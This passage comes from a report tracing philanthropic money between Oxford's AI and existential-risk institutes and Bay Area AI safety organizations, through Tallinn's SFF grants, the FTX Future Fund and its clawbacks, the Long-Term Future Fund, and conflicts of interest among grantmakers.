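The Bay Area organizations received $6.9 million in this round, 2.9 times as much as the Oxford ones. Lightcone got $3.7 million, including $3.0 million from Moskovitz. METR's $2.2 million all came from Tallinn, but almost two-thirds of it was a matching pledge. In Oxford, the China lab received $1.6 million, mostly from Moskovitz, and GovAI received $826,000 from Tallinn.

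These figures exclude three smaller rounds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organizations counted here are unlikely to receive much money from those rounds.

### Tallinn's giving outside SFF

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn publicly committed to giving money each year from 2020 to 2024, with the amount tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2024 he owed the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price, $2,100. That came to $42 million, and he gave $51 million. A fall in the price would have lowered his obligation, so recipients could not have known its final amount until the year was over.

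Tallinn has kept giving since his pledge ended. He reported more than $4 million in grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million for that year's SFF round, which recommended more than three times that amount.

About $12 million of the $51 million in 2024 does not appear in SFF's table. If a tenth of that had gone to the Oxford institutes, the overall ratio would fall from 29 to 15. This is unlikely, since FHI closed in April of that year, but it shows that a small sum could change the ratio substantially.

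In 2023 Tallinn was also the largest donor to Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that recommended $9.6 million in grants. These included $59,200 for "Newberry Bostrom Assistant Hire", apparently to employ an assistant for Bostrom while FHI was still open, and $13,700 for what appears from its title to be a machine learning course in Oxford. Neither grant would change the Oxford total by much.

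His gifts to MIRI are harder to total because the $1.6 million that MIRI credits to him directly may include some of the grants SFF recommended. Adding that to SFF's figure could count the same money twice.

### Does an Estonian's money cross the Atlantic?

It depends on the rule. SFF's account is in California, and most of Tallinn's money for Oxford went to BERI. The three rules divide his grants in SFF's table as follows:

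| Rule | About $1.0 million for Oxford | About $32.8 million for the Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Stays in Europe | Crosses westward |
| Grantmaker, if SFF counts as Californian | Crosses eastward | Stays in California |
| Payee | $731,000 crosses westward to BERI, the rest stays in Europe | Crosses westward |

The rules' results differ most for the $731,000 for FHI and GovAI in 2021. The donor rule treats this money as coming from Estonia, though much of it may never have been there. A fortune in ether and shares of foreign companies has no obvious location, so the rule records where the owner lives.

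Under that rule, Tallinn's $32.8 million is a flow from Europe to California, not far below the $38.9 million that Open Philanthropy sent from California to the Oxford institutes. Measured by donors' homes, transatlantic giving was therefore closer to balanced than it looks from Open Philanthropy's grants alone, but hardly any of the westward money came from Oxford.

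## How much did the FTX Future Fund pay, and how much was taken back?

By the end of June 2022, four months after it opened, the FTX Future Fund had awarded about $132 million, compared with $103 million over eight years for the Open Philanthropy awards in the two main tables above. Only about $20 million of the FTX money was for work on AI, and hardly any of it seems to have gone to an Oxford institute. Nobody has published a total for what the fund actually paid. Effective Ventures (EV) alone gave back $26.8 million.

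### Three ways of giving

In the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the staff planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle spend $1 billion. Five people ran the fund. Their chief, Nick Beckstead, had earlier investigated FHI's 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy. They treated the first year as a test of ways to give away large sums quickly, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported these results:

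| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | Average | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million |
| **Total** | **262** | **$132 million** | **$504,000** | **$20 million** |

The parts don't quite add up to the totals, probably because the fund rounded them.

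The open call ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4 percent. The staff had hoped to attract founders from outside their own circle, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working in the fund's areas of interest or from the effective altruism movement. This may have been due more to the deadline than to who had good ideas, since three weeks gave outsiders little time to hear of a new fund and design a project for it.

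The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, from which they could recommend grants to promising people and projects. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest and otherwise approved it by default, typically within 72 hours, whereas Open Philanthropy's investigations take months.

One regrantor, for example, read a Berkeley law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so that the student could work on the subject full time. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, before the student's job offer from a law firm expired.

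The fund also paid its regrantors, partly based on whether it later chose to support the projects they had started. More than half of them had made no grants by June. Beckstead and colleagues thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. That suggests the regrantors mostly shared the staff's taste, though they also found people the staff had never heard of.

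The regrantors' names are mostly unknown. When a reader of *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* asked for them, the fund replied that it had no plans to publish the list for now. Some regrantors may well have worked at the organizations counted here, but there is no way to tell how many.

The staff chose the remaining 25 grants themselves, without a competition or a regrantor. These made up less than a tenth of the grants but more than half of the money.

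### $100 million, $132 million or more?

The EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund* puts the fund's grants at around $100 million. According to its edit history, an earlier version mentioned the plan to distribute at least $100 million, and an editor replaced that sentence after the collapse, so the figure may be the target rather than the amount granted. The figure may instead exclude regrants, which the fund published on a separate page. Without them, the June total is $99 million.

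The best figure for June is $132 million, because it covers all three methods and comes from the people who made the grants. It is too low for the fund's whole life, since Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) attributes that $160 million to the staff alone and adds $50 million from regrantors.

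The lower total, $160 million, seems more likely. In June the fund expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, which would have brought its total to $157 million, close to the figure in Fortune. If $160 million was already the total for all three methods, ChainCatcher counted the regrants twice. But the fund could have made grants faster over the summer, so $210 million is possible.

All of these totals include both gifts and investments, such as $10 million in the vaccine company HelixNano. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* gives about $32 million for AI safety research in the first four months, while the fund's own table gives $20 million for AI. The higher figure might include groups that the fund filed under effective altruism, but the fund's table is the safer source because Longterm Wiki's text is machine-written.

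### The two sides compared

The fund's website used to list individual grants. The site is gone, and archived copies of the lists may not be complete. The larger sums for the recipients counted here are nevertheless fairly easy to identify:

| Recipient | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | One person's summer at the institute | $7,500 |
| Lightcone | LessWrong, events and office space | $2,000,000 |
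| Center for AI Safety | Payments between May and September 2022 | $6,500,000 |
| ARC | Grant from the FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 |
| BERI | Not given | Not given |

The Bay Area total is $9.75 million, without BERI. A ratio to FHI's $7,500 would be absurd, but the direction is clear enough.

The amounts for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Center for AI Safety are less well supported than the other two. Both appear in Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse*, but the wiki's own check found that the source it cites supports neither. A notice from ARC confirms that it received FTX money. The $6.5 million listed for the Center for AI Safety may include an AI grant of about $5 million that the fund's staff made before July 2022 without naming the recipient. It may also include the fund's award of up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety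 that the center ran, so the table leaves that award out.

Small grants to individuals in Oxford would add little to the Oxford total. By June the fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000, worth $2 million in all. Even if every one had gone to somebody at FHI, GPI or GovAI, the Oxford institutes would have received only about as much as Lightcone did from one award. An unpublicized large grant would matter more. Beckstead and colleagues describe only about a third of the fund's 41 grants of $500,000 or more, and none of the grants they describe went to an Oxford institute.

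FHI's hiring freeze is again a plausible reason for the low figure. Oxford's slow administration was also a poor match for a fund that preferred to approve grants in three days.

The result reverses if one includes the neighbours of the two groups:

| Recipient | Place | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker | London | $15 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, part of EV | Oxford | about $14 million |
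| Our World in Data, a statistics website | Oxford | $7.5 million |
| Ought, which was building an AI research assistant | San Francisco | $5 million |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's award was for general support and belongs under EV. Counting it toward Oxford's total instead would put Oxford ahead of the Bay Area organizations, $14 million to $9.75 million. Longview's award was partly for grants in global priorities research, which is GPI's field, so GPI could have benefited indirectly.

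### Promised but never paid

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned. According to Longterm Wiki, they said they did not expect the fund to honour its commitments and questioned whether the money behind it was legitimate.

The same page lists about $160 million in undisbursed grants. That can't be right if the fund awarded $160 million in total, because it had already paid some of it. EV's two charities received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022, though perhaps not all of that came from the Future Fund.

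EV's figures show that large awards were partly unpaid or were paid by another route. The Centre for Effective Altruism, Longview and the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship programme for high-school students, had awards totalling about $34 million, and all three received FTX money through EV. About $1.5 million of EV's $26.8 million was for other projects, so at most $25.3 million of the awards came through EV, almost $9 million less than the total. Atlas, for example, had an award of $5 million, and EV's American charity had received $2.5 million for it.

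Some of Longview's money may have gone to it directly, which would make the gap smaller. There is no comparable estimate for the fund as a whole.

Researchers lost grants they had been promised, and some had to abandon their doctorates, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

### Why a charity might have to repay a gift

American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's remaining assets, known as the estate, recover certain payments the company made while it was insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this a clawback. Gifts are especially vulnerable to clawbacks because the company got nothing of similar value in return.

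Having to return a grant is worse for a charity than losing future payments. Suppose a charity has been promised $1 million for a project, has received $600,000 and has spent $500,000. If the donor stops paying, the charity must find the remaining $400,000. If the estate also demands the $600,000 back, the charity must find the full $1 million to repay the estate and finish the project.

As Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyers explained in *FTX Examiner Report*, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court received a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies, and the estate's lawyers had begun with the largest. In the papers for EV's settlement, the estate's lawyers told the court that suing many of the smaller recipients to whom EV had passed money on would cost more than it was worth, and that those recipients might have had extra legal defences. A student with a $5,000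 grant therefore faced much less risk than a charity with $5 million.

### What the recipients gave back

Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that EV's two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, gives the British charity's share of the repayment as $4,246,503.16 in its *Charity Inquiry* and says it took no part in the negotiations. The charity confirmed the sum as $4.3 million in Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). The other $22.54 million, 84 percent of the total, came from the American charity. By the payee rule, most of EV's FTX money therefore never went to Britain, even though EV's best-known project is based in Oxford.

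The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. The estate gave up its claim to that money as part of the deal, according to a discussion of the court papers in *Habryka's quick takes*. One participant thought the claim had been weak anyway, because the 2018 gifts came more than four years before the bankruptcy and it would have been harder to show that Bankman-Fried's trading firm was already insolvent when it made them.

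It is unclear who bore the cost. Robinson said the money came either from FTX originally or from another donor who knew of the settlement and supported it. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy, which is reasonable, since few others could have replaced such a sum. EV did not name anyone, but it promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement.

EV also paid the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV nevertheless decided to break itself up and turn its main projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, into independent organizations.

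In the Bay Area, BERI returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. Longterm Wiki reports that ARC returned its $1.25 million, apparently without waiting for a claim, because the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". The wiki also reports that the estate investigated the $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, but doesn't give an outcome. Lightcone also settled with the estate.

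The repayments with known amounts add up to about $28.0 million, of which EV paid 96 percent. The true total is higher, since it should also include repayments from BERI and Lightcone.

### Who still had another donor

FTX's collapse hit recipients on both sides of the Atlantic in the same week because they shared a donor. How badly each was hurt depended more on whether it already had other funding than on where it was based.

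Lightcone had another large donor in Open Philanthropy, which recommended $4.5 million for it over two years in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. This was more than twice the FTX award. Lightcone also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund every year. With this funding, it could keep paying its staff without FTX, although none of the money was strictly a rescue.

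The Center for AI Safety's $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy looks more like a replacement for FTX money. It is dated November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and is not far below what FTX had reportedly paid the center. But Open Philanthropy did not give FTX as the reason, and it would normally have begun work on a grant of that size well before November. EV received $11.4 million in general support in December, and the motive for that grant is just as uncertain.

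Oxford's institutes needed less rescue funding because FTX had given them so little. GPI's awards from Open Philanthropy continued through 2023. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of £1.5 million (about $1.8 million) to EV for the Oxford offices that FHI shared with several other groups. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation* doesn't connect this grant with FTX either. The grant should be counted under EV, but it shows that Open Philanthropy was still helping FHI a year after its last direct award. Adding it to Oxford's total and the $4.5 million for Lightcone to the Bay Area's would change Open Philanthropy's ratio only from 1.6 to 1.7.

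## Did money also go from Oxford to California?

Some money went from Oxford to California, but not much. The main candidate is the Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations and regranted them, increasingly to small projects on AI risk. It belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, later Effective Ventures (EV), which had its main office in Oxford. By July 2021 the fund had awarded $1.14 million to the Bay Area organizations, about 3 percent of what Open Philanthropy awarded to the Oxford institutes. Some of that $1.14 million probably came from America originally.

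### A fund with two legal homes

The Long-Term Future Fund was one of four funds run by EA Funds, which was a project and not a charity. EA Funds' *Fund Management* names two legal bodies behind the project, a charity registered in England and Wales and a tax-exempt organization in the United States.

The American and English bodies both held money for the Long-Term Future Fund. The American body's 2019 tax return, Centre for Effective Altruism's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), lists the four EA Funds among its programmes and gives a San Francisco address, apparently a mailbox. The English body's accounts, Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), list £4.9 million set aside for EA Funds' grants in July 2024. Neither document separates the Long-Term Future Fund from the other three.

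A grant from the fund to MIRI could therefore have gone from San Francisco to Berkeley without passing through a British bank account. Many grants probably did, since an American charity needs to make few checks before paying another. The fund's public reports give the recipient, the amount and often pages of reasoning, but not which of the two bodies paid.

The people who chose the grants were not mainly in Oxford either. Five managers wrote the report on the July 2021 grants, and at least three of them had Bay Area employers. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, worked for Open Philanthropy, Habryka ran LessWrong, and Evan Hubinger was at MIRI. A later list from EA Funds adds a manager from METR and one from a Cambridge laboratory. An employer's address is only a rough guide to where someone lives, especially during the pandemic. Still, if a grantmaker is based where its decisions are made,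 the fund was based at least as much in California as in England.

### What the Bay Area received

The fund's published grants from 2017 to July 2021 come to $6.87 million. The Bay Area organizations received these amounts:

| Recipient | 2017–2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021, to July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $528,994 | $50,000 | $100,000 | – | $678,994 |
| CFAR | $174,021 | $150,000 | – | – | $324,021 |
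| CHAI | – | – | $75,000 | $48,000 | $123,000 |
| BERI | $14,838 | – | – | – | $14,838 |
| **Bay Area organizations** | **$717,853** | **$200,000** | **$175,000** | **$48,000** | **$1,140,853** |
| All grants | $1,027,340 | $1,761,767 | $1,447,697 | $2,633,264 | $6,870,068 |
| Bay Area share | 70% | 11% | 12% | 2% | 17% |

The overall share of 17 percent depends heavily on the July 2018 round, in which MIRI and CFAR received $663,015 of the $917,002 awarded. Beckstead ran the fund then, and the team that replaced him preferred individuals and small projects, which it thought had more use for the money. In August 2019 the new team still recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, but the fund never paid it because CFAR found the money elsewhere, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019).

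Lightcone received nothing from the fund in these years, but the Centre for Effective Altruism had given Habryka £58,825 (about $76,000) to build a new version of LessWrong, through a separate grants programme. The same programme gave Katja Grace £18,385 for AI Impacts.

Individuals are harder to locate because the reports seldom give an address. Three who can be located received a total of $184,440. Nick Hay, a visiting scholar at CHAI, received $150,000 of that, and the rest went to a productivity coach in Berkeley and a doctoral student at Stanford. Three neighbouring groups, Ought, AI Impacts and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, received another $195,000. Including all of these grants raises the Bay Area's share from 17 to 22 percent, and the true figure must be somewhat higher.

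The fund then grew quickly. Its report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists $12.16 million in payouts, nearly twice what it had awarded in all the years in the table. The Bay Area organizations received about $240,000 of this if their share stayed at 2 percent, or $2.1 million if it returned to 17 percent. The lower figure seems more likely, since the average grant was only $37,000, which suits a person better than an institute. But 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) lists another 13 such grantees, who received $529,819 over the next 11 months. Some of these grantees may have been in Berkeley.

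EA Funds also sent money to Oxford. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $177,000 to help GovAI become a nonprofit, and ARM Fund's *Grants* lists $231,608 for Noemi Dreksler, a researcher at GovAI, to survey the public and experts. A sister fund for effective altruism projects gave $14,000 to GPI and $200,000 to the Future of Humanity Foundation, which was apparently set up to support FHI. These four grants total about $623,000, more than half of what the Bay Area organizations received up to July 2021.

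### Whose money was it?

Under the donor rule, a grant from the fund counts as Oxford money only if the donor lived in Oxford. Donors' home addresses aren't public, but some of the largest sums came from elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records two grants from Open Philanthropy, worth $7,783,000 over two years, for this fund and its sister fund to pass on. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy later planned to match donations to each of the two funds two to one, up to $3.5 million per fund. The matching was meant to make EA Funds less reliant on Open Philanthropy, which suggests that it had been heavily reliant before.

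Some of this money went from San Francisco, through a charity run partly from Oxford, to a researcher in Berkeley, a few miles from where it started. Counting by payee could record this as two transfers across the Atlantic, while counting by donor records none.

The fund is now closing. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, a joint announcement, set July 2025 as the target for both projects to leave EV as a single organization. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers later decided to step back, partly because unusual grants, such as those to individuals and companies, had caused legal difficulties for the charity. Of the roughly $3.7 million left, the managers kept control of about $2.8 million and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka had started. The other $0.9 million was to start a new AI fund at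 the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Lightcone runs the process by which funders choose grants, which doesn't make it the recipient of the $2.8 million. It agreed to waive its usual 5 percent fee, which would have been up to $140,000.

### Following $675,000 from Tallinn

In the spring of 2021 the fund was short of money. It expected to spend $3–8 million that year, and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) mentions an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $1–1.5 million. The fund received $675,000 "from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund", according to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

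The same report lists 18 grants, worth $982,469. The largest, $200,000, went to a forecasting tournament on existential risk run by three American researchers. GovAI, in Oxford, received the second largest, $177,000, for legal costs, its first two hires and three months' salary for the person setting up the nonprofit. Hay, working under Russell and Critch at CHAI in Berkeley, received the third largest, $150,000, to build simulations in which an AI has to learn how to fit in with a group.

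Nobody can say exactly how much of Hay's grant came from Tallinn, because the fund pooled its donations. If the fund spent all of Tallinn's $675,000 on these 18 grants, his money made up 69 percent of the round, or about $103,000 of Hay's $150,000. If it spread his money evenly over the $3 million to $8 million it expected to spend that year, his share of Hay's grant was $13,000 to $34,000. By the same calculation, his share of GovAI's grant was between $15,000 and $122,000.

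GovAI left the university in 2021, but Effective Ventures lists it as one of its own projects until 15 November 2024. Some or all of GovAI's $177,000 grant may therefore have been a transfer within the charity's own accounts.

Under the donor rule, the $675,000 is Estonian money. The part that reached GovAI stayed in Europe, and the part that reached Hay went to the United States. Hay's part could be called returning American money only if it is traced from SFF's account in Silicon Valley, and Oxford money only if it is traced from the English charity. The fund's managers don't say whether that charity or its American sister received the $675,000. In SFF's totals, this money should be counted under EV, not CHAI.

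### Payments in Effective Ventures' accounts

The English charity's accounts are firmer evidence of money leaving Oxford, because they record the charity's own grants. In the year to June 2024, the charity gave £173,196 (about $220,000) to the Alignment Research Center and £78,717 to FAR AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The accounts don't link either payment to a particular fund. The following year's accounts list no grants to any of the Bay Area organizations, but they combine £1.2 million of small grants into a single line without naming the recipients.

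EV, an English charity, made these payments to California, but the money may not have originated in England, since EV depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its income.

A much larger sum went to the charity's American sister, which received £1,750,000 in the year to June 2025 and sent £1,071,421 back, leaving a net transfer west of about £679,000. But EV was breaking up that year, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours left the English charity in March 2025. Grants charged to 80,000 Hours rose from £47,440 to £1.8 million, so the £1,750,000 may well have been its own money moving to a new legal entity. The payment is therefore weak evidence that Oxford was funding AI research in California.

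### Did the institutes pay each other?

FHI, GPI and GovAI could also have paid Bay Area organizations directly, for example by subcontracting research or funding a fellowship. The totals here come from donors' and grantmakers' records, which would not show such payments. While the three were part of the university, their bills went through its accounts, which were not examined for these totals. The totals are therefore not evidence for or against such payments.

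EV's accounts cover a small part of the gap, because EV held some money for FHI and GPI outside the university. In July 2023 it held £249,403 for FHI. It spent £70,689 over the next year and recorded the other £178,714 as a reduction in income, perhaps because a donor took it back when FHI closed. For GPI it spent £222,589 in the same year and £4,213 the year after. Spending for both institutes came to less than £300,000 in total, and it is very unlikely that all of it went to California.

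Help also went from Berkeley to Oxford, through BERI's services for FHI and GovAI. SFF's table lists about $731,000 from Tallinn for this in 2021. Working out how much BERI spent in each place would require its payroll and invoices, which these totals aren't based on.

A smaller case is better documented. In 2019 Sören Mindermann was starting a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford on a stipend of £15,000 a year, with Dafoe of FHI as a co-supervisor. He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for enough to roughly double his income, and it gave him $36,982. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, thought university budget rules made it hard for FHI to pay for such things itself. He argued that funders should usually step in when an institute like FHI faces such obstacles. He also wrote that he was "not currently very excited" about the work of Dafoe's team, but trusted Bostrom and others at FHI enough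 to support the grant anyway.

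## Did the same people decide grants on both sides?

Yes, in several cases. Nick Beckstead made the case for Open Philanthropy's largest awards to Oxford, and he also chose grants to Berkeley for another fund. A single committee set the size of Open Philanthropy's 2020 awards to MIRI, FHI, GPI and GovAI. These are the main overlaps:

| Who decided | Oxford | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, at Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund | FHI, 2017 and 2018; GPI, 2018 and 2021 | MIRI and CFAR, 2018 |
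| Open Philanthropy's committee | FHI, GPI and GovAI, 2020; FHI, 2021 | MIRI, 2019 and 2020 |
| The Long-Term Future Fund's managers | GovAI, 2021 | A visiting scholar at CHAI, 2021 |
| The FTX Future Fund's staff | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2022 | Lightcone, 2022 |

### Beckstead at three funders

Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI before he became a grantmaker. By 2020 he oversaw a substantial part of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, according to *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020*. Open Philanthropy names him as the investigator of FHI's $12.25 million award. He also investigated FHI's general support the year before, GPI's first grant, and GPI's 2021 renewal. The four awards total $20.7 million, of which FHI received $14.2 million. Together they make up 53 percent of what Open Philanthropy awarded to the Oxford institutes.

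Senior colleagues still had to approve these awards, so Beckstead had a great deal of influence over them, but probably not the last word.

Nick Beckstead had more discretion at the Long-Term Future Fund, which he ran in its early years. In July 2018, the month of FHI's big award, most of that fund's money went to MIRI and CFAR. He moved again in November 2021 to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation, according to the EA Forum page *Nick Beckstead*. He ran the foundation's Future Fund until he resigned a year later.

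An organization that won money from both Open Philanthropy and FTX had not necessarily convinced two independent sets of judges. The FTX Future Fund described the grants its staff chose as a continuation of work Beckstead knew well from Open Philanthropy, and it thanked colleagues there for their help. It also copied Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit on university overheads.

Open Philanthropy did not bar investigators from handling grants to people they knew. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* argues that such a ban would make it pass over some of its best opportunities. Investigators instead have to tell the colleagues who approve the grant about any relationship that might matter. Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy also published these disclosures. It then stopped publishing them by default and took most of the old ones off its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and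 grantees.

FHI's big award and GPI's first grant both came after that change, and neither entry mentions a relationship. A reader who saw only the FHI entry would not learn that the investigator used to work there. This is no sign that Beckstead hid anything from his colleagues, since his public biography included his time at FHI.

The rules are similar today. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to disclose certain close relationships without being asked, and acknowledges that its investigators are "often closely tied" to the funders and grantees in their fields.

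### The committee that set the amounts

For several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy replaced the single investigator with a group, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. In 2020 the committee set the amounts for MIRI, GPI, FHI's doctoral positions and Research Scholars Programme, and GovAI. It also set them for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the San Francisco nonprofit Ought, and an Oxford office that FHI and GPI were to share with two other groups. These awards total about $20.5 million.

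The committee also set the size of MIRI's 2019 grant and of FHI's $3.1 million award for early-career researchers in 2021. Altogether it decided about 24 percent of Open Philanthropy's money for the Oxford institutes and 70 percent of its money for MIRI. MIRI expected the 2019 and 2020 grants to cover roughly 60 percent of its budget for two years, so the committee's votes largely determined how big MIRI could be.

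Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how grant sizes were decided. The committee's members, who were staff and "trusted outside advisors", read material from the organizations and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organization could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the size of each grant.

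Suppose five members have $10 million to divide. Four vote to give MIRI $2 million, and the fifth votes to give it $7 million. Averaging the votes gives MIRI $3 million, while a majority vote would probably give it $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging because it wanted one person's unusual judgment to count.

Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth member thinks MIRI should get $3 million and votes that way, MIRI gets only $2.2 million. To bring the average up to $3 million, the member has to vote for $7 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s S-Process, in which recommenders take turns allocating money, doesn't reward exaggeration in this way. Nothing suggests that committee members did exaggerate, and colleagues who had just discussed the grants in a meeting might have noticed if they had.

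Averaging the votes limits how much one member could do for a friend. In a committee of five, a member who raises their vote for a grantee by $1 million raises the grant by $200,000. This is an improvement on relying on one investigator, unless the other members share the same friends. If everyone on the committee is close to MIRI or FHI, the average will be as favourable as the individual votes.

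Open Philanthropy never published the committee members' names or number. Beckstead is an obvious candidate, since he was a senior staff member and had led the creation of its effective altruism programme. The outside advisers are harder to guess. Open Philanthropy had already used at least one Oxford academic as a grant investigator. Open Philanthropy's *The Center for Election Science* lists the philosopher Will MacAskill as an investigator for a $628,600 grant in December 2017. The recipient was an American nonprofit that promotes alternative voting methods and had nothing to do with AI. MacAskill may or may not have sat on the committee, but Open Philanthropy did not reserve the work of investigating grants for its own staff in California.

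The members presumably had to disclose their ties to one another before voting, but the public entries for MIRI, GPI and FHI's doctoral positions list none. An outsider can look up where a named investigator used to work, but can't do this for the members of an anonymous committee.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the committee's weaknesses, calling its members "a small set of close-in people". It said it was not vetting these organizations as thoroughly as it would have liked, even though it was providing so much of their funding. It also worried that other donors believed its investigations went deeper than they did. A donor who gave to MIRI in 2020 because Open Philanthropy had just awarded it $7.7 million would have made that mistake.

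The committee was meant to help with this by involving more people. It lasted until February 2022, when Open Philanthropy handed its work to two permanent teams.

### The Future Fund's team

*Announcing the Future Fund* lists a team of four: Beckstead, MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined them by June 2022. Beckstead and MacAskill had the strongest ties to Oxford, Beckstead through FHI and MacAskill because he taught philosophy at the university and had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism there. Yet the fund gave applicants a postal address in Berkeley. If the fund counts as based there, its $2 million for Lightcone is a local grant under the grantmaker rule, although the money came from the Bahamas.

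The FTX Future Fund's most awkward decision was to award about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which belonged to Effective Ventures (EV). When FTX collapsed, Beckstead sat on the boards of both EV charities and MacAskill sat on the board of the British one. Both were probably already trustees when the fund made the award. If so, two of the four or five people running the fund also had a legal duty to act in the recipient's interests.

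The award may still have been a good one. The centre ran conferences and supported student groups around the world, and Open Philanthropy had given it $7.5 million the year before. But Beckstead and MacAskill were in a position to help decide both whether to offer the money and how to use it. They might have left the decision to colleagues, but that would have made a very small team even smaller. After FTX collapsed, they withdrew from EV's decisions about it.

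The FTX Future Fund checked for conflicts of interest when its regrantors, who were outsiders with small budgets, recommended grants. Its June update doesn't describe a similar check on the grants its own staff chose, which were worth more than twice as much. The update's description of the award to the centre doesn't mention the trustees.

### Recommenders and fund managers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses changing groups of recommenders, which spreads its decisions among more people. It names only the recommenders who agree to be named, as it did with the six who took part in the second half of 2023. The list of names can therefore help identify ties between recommenders and recipients, but it can't rule any out. Andrew Critch, who set up SFF and later received money through it for his own research, is the best-known link between the process and a recipient. His role in setting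 up the process is not, on its own, evidence that he scored applicants or recommended a grant to himself.

SFF's recommenders may publicly disown a grant, a safeguard that the other funders lack, though nobody did so in that round. They may also publish their own scores, as long as they protect the anonymity of colleagues who want it. But recommenders and donors can talk outside the formal process as much as they like, and those conversations leave no public record.

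A change of recommenders may have made a large difference to GovAI, which received $5,000 through SFF in the second half of 2023 and up to $756,000 in 2025. The later round had more money and included matching pledges, so the new recommenders don't explain the whole increase. Still, it is hard to believe that the same group of friends would have changed its mind about GovAI that much in two years.

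The Long-Term Future Fund drew on a smaller pool of people. Asya Bergal was chairing it when she joined Open Philanthropy, a hire that *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)* (Romero, 2021) announced in June 2021. Habryka was one of its managers in 2019, when it awarded $150,000 to CFAR, the charity that legally housed his project, LessWrong.

The Long Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy, predicted that a significant fraction of the fund's grants would go to people and organizations its managers already had a relationship with. Relatively few conflicts of interest would therefore stop a grant or force a manager to withdraw completely. To compensate, managers would be very open about their ties, including any romantic relationship with an applicant, when they recommended a grant.

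The fund and Open Philanthropy both thought that excluding people with ties would mean losing too many good grants. Open Philanthropy kept the disclosures internal, while the fund planned to show them to its donors. The fund's approach is better for outsiders trying to judge a grant, but applicants may not want the public to know whom they are dating or living with.

Some grantmakers published no conflict-of-interest policies. Jeff Kaufman looked for them at a few effective altruism organizations, including some that make grants, and found that many had none. Kaufman, who was asking for better rules, disclosed his own ties to the organizations he was writing about. His wife worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his employer had received money from Open Philanthropy.

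### Good judgment or helping friends?

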